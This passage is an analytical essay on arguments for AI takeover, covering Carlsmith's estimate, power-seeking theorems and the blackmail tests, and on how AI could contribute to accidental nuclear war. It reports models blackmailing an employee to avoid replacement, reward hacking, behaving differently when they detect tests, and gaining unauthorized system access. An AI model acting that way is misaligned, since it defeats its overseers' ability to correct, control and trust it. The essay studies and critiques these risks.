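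In the same survey, the barrier to digital minds that respondents mentioned most often was a catastrophe before anyone had created one, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. Someone who became more worried about an unconscious AI taking over would therefore have a reason to lower their estimate for digital minds.

Turning these numbers into a probability of takeover would require two more estimates. For any given date,

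P(takeover) = P(takeover | conscious AI) × P(conscious AI) + P(takeover | no conscious AI) × P(no conscious AI).

The surveys give only the probability of conscious AI. If the chance of takeover were 5% both with and without conscious AI, it would be 5% overall, whether the chance of conscious AI was 20% or 65%. The chance of takeover could differ between the two cases even if consciousness had no effect, because rapid progress in AI might make both conscious AI and takeover more likely. To show that sentience itself raises the risk, someone would have to compare sentient and non-sentient systems with the same abilities and goals, and explain what difference sentience made.

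## How a goal-directed system could come to act against people

If feelings do not decide whether a system is dangerous, the argument that an AI could take over has to rest on the system's goals and capabilities. The argument usually has four steps: training gives a system a goal that nobody intended, the system becomes capable enough to plan around people, people are in the way of that goal, and their efforts to correct the system fail.

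The argument can fail at any of these steps. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early version of it as a fault tree, a method Critch and Russell also used. The tree starts with a "seed AI" that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds humans. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe. The system gains its power if such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the seed, and containment fails. It uses that power catastrophically if its developers fail to make its goals safe, it doesn't make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it.

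The most widely discussed version of this argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It puts less weight on runaway self-improvement and doesn't assume that one system comes to dominate the world.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers mostly don't write goals into modern AI systems. They search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what it aims at. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes two ways this can go wrong, although he doubts that either leads to a takeover.

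Reward mis-specification occurs when the reward measures something other than what people want. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a different goal that happened to score well in training, even though the reward was correct. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

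These failures fall far short of a takeover. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, but it would be no cause for concern. Thorstad says the argument works only if the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values some other goal so much that achieving it outweighs that harm.

Thorstad thinks that capable language models are unlikely to be so badly misaligned, because they understand instructions much better than the simple agents in these examples. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

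GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do when pursuing a goal, because a model can state a moral reason without acting on it. For example, models that blackmail people in tests could presumably explain what is wrong with blackmail.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. If so, even a very intelligent system might not recognize that its goal was bad and drop it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to adopt winning or reducing poverty as a goal.

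The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, as Carlsmith points out. High intelligence and decent goals could still tend to occur together in the systems people build, for instance because of how people train them. So the thesis defeats one argument for feeling safe, but it does not show how often training will produce a dangerous goal.

Barrett and Baum mention another hope, that intelligent minds will become cooperative because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this when AI systems are much more powerful than humans, because the incentive to cooperate depends partly on how much power each side has.

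### The ability to plan around people

To act against people, a system would need certain abilities as well as a bad goal. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent how gaining or losing power would affect their plans, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

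*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds situational awareness as a precondition. Some systems would have to represent that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without this awareness, a system could hardly behave well in training in order to act differently later.

This might not happen if nobody needs goal-directed systems. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that collections of specialized programs, none of which plan far ahead, would do most of the work. Even a capable planner may have goals that end with its task. A system whose only goal is to finish today's accounts would gain nothing from having power over people next year.

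### Why people would be in the way

The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a system reason to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any simple goal could be unsafe for this reason. A system whose only goal was to play chess well could hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that some things, such as staying in operation and having resources, raise the chance of achieving many different goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

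Bostrom claims both that power would help an agent achieve its goals and that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad argues that the first may be true and the second false. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for a takeover needs a still stronger claim, that many systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for instrumental convergence makes the first claim very plausible, but it supports the last only if we also assume that the system cares little about people's control over their own future.

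A system that cared little about people could act against them without judging them worthless. Carlsmith says it need not hate humans, or even want their atoms for something else. Harming people might serve its goal if they tried to switch it off or competed with it for resources.

A machine that was removing obstacles would have no reason to kill people who posed no threat to it, unlike one that thought humanity deserved to die. It might not need to kill anyone, because it could pay or persuade people instead. Carlsmith thinks its main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. But its indifference could still be fatal if it used up the food, water or energy that people need to survive.

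An indifferent system could accurately understand everything people value and still harm them, unless those values counted for enough in its choices. Proving humanity's worth, which might save people in the popular story, would not by itself prevent the harm.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the instrumental convergence argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they published in its final version in 2021. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as

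Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in *s* itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The factor at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve a range of goals.

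According to the theorem, if the options available from one state include all those available from another, after some relabelling, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. A related result is that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal.

In one example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. It can stay forever in four states: shutdown, one state in the left room, and two in the right. An agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future can do at least as well as staying in the best of those four, so shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is the highest of the four. If the rewards are shuffled at random and there are no ties, that happens a quarter of the time, so shutdown is the best choice in at most a quarter of cases.

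The original theorem guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown was optimal in at least half of cases. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved the three-quarters figure in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

The result assumes that the agent acts optimally, but it doesn't require a survival instinct or any human-like motive. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents" and covers learned policies in a separate chapter.

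Thorstad's main objection is that a result about most reward functions need not hold for most systems that people will train. He notes that shuffling his own values would produce many versions of him who rob old ladies, but he could not easily have turned out that way. The theorem also doesn't account for how training favours some goals over others. This objection seems right, and it means that the three-quarters figure is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

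He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would instead see that these states are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

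The Dreamland example does not refute a simpler argument that a system would have reason to avoid shutdown. A system that wants something in the outside world usually can't bring it about while counting sheep or switched off. But this argument depends on the system having such a goal, which the theorem cannot show.

Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also does not show that it would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

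Thorstad goes further, saying that even imperfect training should teach a superintelligence that disempowering humanity would be worse than shutting itself down. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how well training will work, which the two sides disagree about in the first step.

### How correction could fail

Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, would work against the people trying to contain it. Even so, he thinks people could well succeed, especially if the early failures were small. If a deployed system stole money or seized some infrastructure, for example, people could respond with product recalls, new laws, or a worldwide ban on certain systems. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to countries such as the US using less nuclear power, and human cloning has largely been avoided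 for ethical reasons.

Correction might still fail for several reasons:

- AI capabilities could improve so quickly that people have little time to learn from early failures.
- Safe systems could be more expensive or less capable, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage unless everyone accepted the same limits.
- A system with long-term goals could behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of getting caught.
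- People might be unable to remove a system, or unwilling to pay the price of doing so, and end up sharing power with it.

Barrett and Baum's tree includes two more ways to stop a system at this stage. Other AI systems could keep it in check, or people could deter it by ensuring that an attack would go against its own interests. Both are harder to count on if the system is much more capable than people and other AI systems. Using AI systems as guards also requires someone to make sure that the guards have safe goals.

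### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table also shows the product of the probabilities up to each premise.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, strategically aware planners | 65% | 65% | Progress could be slower |
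| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialized systems might be enough |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Earlier failures might lead people to act |
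| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | People might still contain it |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Carlsmith rounded his estimate to 5%, but in May 2022 he wrote that it had risen to more than 10%.

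Modest changes to the premises' probabilities can change their product considerably. Treating the first premise as certain and keeping the other probabilities gives about 8%. Raising each of the middle four probabilities by ten percentage points doubles the original result to about 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave a range from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

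Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the probabilities are hard to estimate because people may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite several warnings, for example, institutions have probably been coping badly, which should raise the probability of the next premise. Carlsmith took this into account, but it is hard to know whether he adjusted enough.

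Long arguments can also produce low probabilities because people hesitate to put any premise close to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, since he already had the six-step version in mind. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

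The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. A less capable system might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. On the other hand, he doubts the picture as a whole, because it is "a very specific way things could go" and such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also says most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

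The separate premises are therefore more useful than the total. Thorstad, for example, objects mainly to the third and fourth, and could accept the first two without expecting a takeover.

### Blackmail tests and what followed

Researchers can test parts of this argument in the laboratory on existing models. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers had a model act as an assistant inside a fictional company, with a goal such as serving American interests. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that someone planned to replace it and that an employee who could block its goal was having an affair. The researchers tested whether it would use the affair to blackmail the employee.

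Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test, with Claude Opus 4 doing so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic then changed its safety training, and it reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

Part of that improvement may come from models recognizing the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, which describes the model's testing. Anthropic ran an expanded set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, but decided not to report the full results. The model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation.

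An outside attempt to repeat the tests ran into a similar difficulty. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) studied whether a particular way of prompting models to reason about ethics would reduce harmful actions in a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. It found no harmful actions in any of 16 test conditions, so it could not show whether the prompting helped. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

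*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures, in which frontier models acting as autonomous agents in simulations sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do. They also weaken the case that the perfect blackmail scores mean the wider problem has gone away.

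In the version of the blackmail test described above, the researchers supplied the goal and made a person an obstacle to it, so the results are mostly evidence about the third step of the takeover argument. They don't show that training gives a model a long-term goal of its own, or that a model could defeat a serious effort to correct it.

### Are the models scheming or following a script?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and take the possibility of scheming seriously. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly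 prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are repeating several of those mistakes. Many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack good control conditions, or have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers also describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler description would do.

One of their examples is a model told both to finish a task no matter what and to shut down. When the model sometimes keeps working, people may report that it is resisting shutdown. But if a model was told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, nobody would see its wavering as a threat to humanity. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, it shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so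 in ordinary use. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't reveal what the actor wants.

The blackmail test's reported purpose gives this criticism some support. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the aim was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario chosen for that purpose can show that blackmail by an AI is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how common it is.

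The actor comparison is less reassuring, because a model playing a ruthless assistant could have access to a real email account. If ordinary users can accidentally set up a similar role, the harm would be the same whether or not the model really wanted anything. Anthropic has also reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, so not all of the evidence comes from fictional companies.

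Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) provide some of the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on conflicts in which it had to do something harmful or lose its assigned goal. They varied how they presented each conflict but kept the conflict itself the same.

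When the model answered only by choosing between two options, its choices depended on the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, which together explained over half of the variation in cases held back from the analysis. Putting the conflicts in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, which is evidence against the idea that elaborate stories draw out the bad behaviour. The model chose the harmful action in 48% of responses when it described its next step in words, but in 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

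They then placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, with 1,880 runs in each version. The harmful-action rate was 45% when the instructions described the conflict and identified the harmful action as the only way to save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work out which action would save the goal, and to 3% when it also had to find the relevant messages.

This supports the view that a headline rate depends heavily on how much the researchers arranged in advance. The model was not necessarily safe in the last version, because in 84% of those runs it neither took the harmful action nor clearly refused it. In the remaining runs, it took the harmful action roughly one time in six. Some of the unresolved runs may have involved a safe alternative, while in others the model may have failed to connect the facts. A more capable model would probably connect them more often,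 and these results can't show whether it would then refuse.

The blackmail rates and perfect scores don't estimate the chance of a takeover. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader judgement, that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report, but Anthropic is judging its own models. The judgement also doesn't cover the more capable planners in Carlsmith's argument.

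## How AI could contribute to an accidental nuclear war

An accidental nuclear war could begin with a false alarm from warning software, or with a government believing a mistake in an intelligence summary. Neither would require an AI system with a goal of its own.

Whether such an error leads to war depends on a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures it uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) pointed out that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, although fiction focuses on the final step, where a computer fires the missiles.

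### From sensor to launch

The warning chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and radars that track missiles in flight. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the US systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, with the aim of showing operators fewer false tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or flag odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

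A filter of this kind can dismiss signs of a real missile, or pass on a false alarm that now appears to have been checked. Past launches provide good training data for familiar missiles, but are less helpful for a new type of missile or an unusual reflection of sunlight.

Operators at a warning centre then combine the reports and decide whether to raise the alarm. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. That could help when there is too much data for people to read in time. But a single combined score may hide a disagreement that an operator could see on two separate displays, such as when satellite data shows missiles and radar data doesn't.

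Officers also have to work out what a launch means, since it could be a test or an attack on another country. Agahi notes that this requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. AI is already being adopted for this kind of work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among AI's uses across the nuclear enterprise. A mistaken interpretation can be harder to catch than a false radar track, because it seems plausible and there may be no instrument to check it against.

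The assessment and advice about the options then go to whoever can order a nuclear strike, which in the US is the president alone. Schneider, an expert quoted by Futurism, has heard US commanders say they want someone who can take "all the results from a war game" and use them in a crisis. They could easily give that job to a language model, although such models have often chosen nuclear use in simulated crises. A slanted summary could mislead the leader, and so could a list of options that leaves out a peaceful one.

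People still have to authenticate a nuclear launch order and carry it out. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer quotes a study that found that nuclear command and control has for decades used "automation but not autonomy". RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in these systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they added that this could change if states built AI into the decision chain or AI gained unauthorized access.

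The Soviet Union came closest to automating the order to launch nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was a partly automated way to order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* to show that the question of machines and nuclear weapons is old.

### Three false alarms

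Nuclear warning systems have produced serious false alarms without modern AI. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked the raw satellite and radar readings, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert.

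On 3 June 1980, a failing computer chip corrupted the messages NORAD was sending to other command posts, replacing 0s with 2s in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers kept changing, the command posts didn't all see the same thing, and NORAD's sensors showed no attack. The officers concluded that the equipment was at fault.

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported one US missile and then several more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the heat of rocket motors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to report the warning as a real attack. He thought the US was unlikely to start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch.

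Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that most people who call for a "human in the loop" have Petrov in mind. Some credit him with saving the world, which is possible but hard to establish, because other people between him and the launch order might also have doubted the warning.

The errors began in the warning computers in 1979, the communications equipment in 1980 and the satellites in 1983. Each time, people checked the alarm against information that did not depend on the faulty part. In 1979 and 1980 this was other sensor data. In 1983 Petrov could also use his knowledge of how a sensible enemy would attack.

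Better software would probably have helped in 1980, because a program that checks for malfunctions should be able to flag a missile count that fluctuates while the sensors detect nothing. Agahi argues more generally that technical failures caused several past alarms and that AI could help operators recognize such failures.

The 1979 case is less encouraging because exercise data is supposed to look like an attack. A program that judged the warning by its resemblance to an attack might have called it highly credible. The officers needed to know where the data had come from. In 1983, software might have learned to recognize sunlight reflected off clouds if its training had included enough examples, but the satellite system was new and nobody had prepared it for such reflections.

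### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the events a system examines is a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%.

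Among a million events, 100 would be attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless events, so only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

These numbers are for illustration. Nobody can measure the true rate of attacks, since no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. But they show which improvements would make the most difference:

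| Per million events | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| It raises half as many false alarms | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| It raises a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| A second, independent system must also raise the alarm | 98 | 1 | 99% |

Even if engineers halved the false alarms, about five alarms in six would still be false. Adding a second system with the same error rates would help far more, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both systems rely on the same faulty data, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance that the attack is real stays at 9%. A state that used one AI model to interpret all its sensors could lose much of the protection that independent systems provide, even if it kept every sensor.

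A 9% chance of a nuclear attack is also far too high to ignore. The sensible response is to check the alarm, but people may stop checking properly if they trust the machine too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence is called automation bias. It can get worse as the machine improves, because operators see fewer mistakes and have less reason to doubt the next alarm.

Suppose a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms and its operators reject 90% of them, so 100 get through. An upgrade cuts the false alarms to 500, but the operators come to trust the system and reject only 70%. Now 150 get through, more than before the upgrade. If the operators had stayed as careful as before, only 50 would have. The rejection rates are invented, so the example shows only that this could happen, but that possibility is why testing the software alone isn't enough.

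A recent case in conventional war shows how people can pass on an AI's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act.

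An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on the ship's manifest. According to CNN, the chatbot combined public and classified information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind that military officials trust, and sent it out. Aircraft and a boarding party were ready when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

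That account depends on unnamed sources, and stopping a Chinese ship is still far short of using nuclear weapons. The mistake is relevant because it spread when the second use of AI put the chatbot's guess into a format that readers associate with careful human work, which gave them less reason to ask where it had come from. People were in charge throughout and still nearly acted on it. They caught the mistake much as the officers did in 1979, by checking what the report was based on.

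### Less time and less reliable information

Singer puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that new hypersonic glide weapons could reduce it to less than ten. These weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender may detect them later, even though they don't fly much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles.

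The single-digit figure may be too pessimistic for a country with working infrared satellites, which should still see the booster rocket at launch. Radar confirmation would come late, however. The base-rate calculation shows how much that confirmation matters, and a leader who can't wait for it may have to decide on the satellite alert alone. Anti-satellite weapons threaten the satellite warning too. The Irregular Warfare Center describes Russia's progress with both kinds of weapon and considers the time for a human to verify an alert shorter than at any point since the Cold War.

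AI could give officials back some of this time by sorting sensor data faster than people can, but it could also leave them less of it. If AI lets the other side act faster, officials may feel they have to rely on their own AI to keep up, and Williams questions what human control would mean then. In Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Tong Zhao of Princeton University says extremely short timelines could give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. Time pressure also affects the leader. Singer points out that some of the most dangerous US ideas in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and that officials had time to drop them.

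Deepfakes (convincing fake videos, images or recordings) could do harm by changing what a leader expects before any alarm sounds. Erin Dumbacher argues this in Foreign Affairs, in an article summarized by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* Soon after Russia's 2022 invasion, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another convinced people that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilization. Dumbacher fears that a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy is about to strike first. Singer adds that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

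A fake video can change how a leader interprets a heat signature detected by a satellite, even though it can't produce one. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, about 91% of the alarms from the warning system described above would be correct. It would therefore be reasonable for a leader to take an alarm more seriously in a real crisis. But if a deepfake or a faulty AI assessment had convinced the leader that there was a crisis, the same reasoning could lead even a leader who understood base rates to the wrong answer.

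Two countries can mislead each other even when no evidence is faked. Suppose that software in one country reports unusual military activity in the other, and the government puts its bombers on alert as a precaution. Software in the other country correctly reports the bombers, and that government moves its missiles out of their bases. The first country's software then detects the missiles, which seems to confirm the original fear. Every report after the first could be accurate, and each government could still become convinced that the other was preparing to attack.

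The faster each side reacts, the fewer chances people have to telephone the other side and ask what is happening. Singer thinks interactions between opposing military AIs will be especially hard to predict because no country will reveal what its systems can do. The first serious test of how these systems interact may therefore take place during a real confrontation.

AI systems could contribute to nuclear war even if they control only conventional weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes how an incident between conventionally armed autonomous weapons could escalate. It also describes a slower route, in which such weapons change the balance of conventional power and the countries that fall behind become more tempted to use nuclear weapons.

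### Slovic and Lin on human judgement

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that today's AI systems could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. The AI would only have to make ordinary human weaknesses worse. It would not have to launch anything, recommend a strike or intend harm. Slovic and Lin argue that better information would not be enough to solve the problem.

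One of those weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths may register as a statistic. Another is that a single aim, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, can crowd out everything else. The long-term effects of nuclear war, such as ruined agriculture and mass starvation, are harder to picture, so they may get too little weight.

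The main evidence is an experiment in which nearly 3,000 US adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the US could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million.

When participants later saw both strikes side by side, they noticed the difference, and support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, because 100,000 deaths seemed moderate compared with 2 million.

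The casualty figures were explicit in both parts of the experiment, and changing the options was enough to change participants' answers without lying to them. Similarly, an AI system that prepares options for a leader could make a smaller nuclear strike look reasonable by adding one extreme option, even if every statement it produced were true.

AI would add pressure by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation for something worse. The danger in this case comes from the official's interpretation. Slovic and Lin also expect AI to speed up escalation, leaving less time to correct such misreadings.

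The experiment is good evidence that the way someone presents a choice affects support for nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about a real crisis, because survey respondents don't have a president's advisers or responsibilities. The experiment also didn't compare decisions with and without AI, so applying its results to AI is an inference. That inference seems reasonable, since somebody has to choose what a leader sees and AI is beginning to help with that, but we don't know how large the effect would be.

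### Singer on why leaders will keep control

Singer, who writes about the future of war, argues in a June 2026 article for AI Frontiers that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making it more likely that humans will.

Part of his case is technical. Nobody should trust an AI system with a nuclear decision if an enemy could manipulate it through false inputs, and it has proved very hard to make systems resistant to this. There is also no training data from nuclear wars. His main reason is political. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgement and wouldn't hand over the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has operational authority over nuclear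 weapons.

Singer thinks militaries have little use for AI when launching nuclear weapons. Conventional forces need it to repeatedly find moving targets, strike them and check whether they have been hit. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen beforehand. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

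A government is therefore unlikely to openly put an AI in charge of launch. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though. A state would probably not publish a request for its most secret nuclear software. The lack of data from nuclear wars is a problem for a system that decides whether to fight one, but a system that detects missiles can learn from many test launches. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which shows that a state worried about losing its leaders may accept a good deal of automation.

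A leader might also want automation because it frightens the enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a leader who doesn't trust a machine's judgement could still have a reason to let it control a threat. Singer's argument about leaders' self-confidence doesn't rule this out.

Singer thinks the more realistic dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and speed. China has deterred the US with about 600 warheads against 3,700, so a country can have far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival and still feel fairly safe. But leaders seem to fear that a rival with a modest lead in AI could dominate them, and that they might never catch up. That fear can make every technical advance by the other side look like an emergency.

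An enemy's AI capabilities are also harder to count than its ships or missiles. Singer compares the present with the years before the First World War, when leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. They in fact favoured the defender, but the belief had already helped to push countries into war. Many people now believe that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. That belief could be dangerous if leaders act on it, even if it is false.

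Singer agrees with Slovic and Lin that a human would probably make the final decision, and that the danger is that AI could leave that person with less time or a worse understanding of what was happening. Neither argument depends on AI being superintelligent or hostile.

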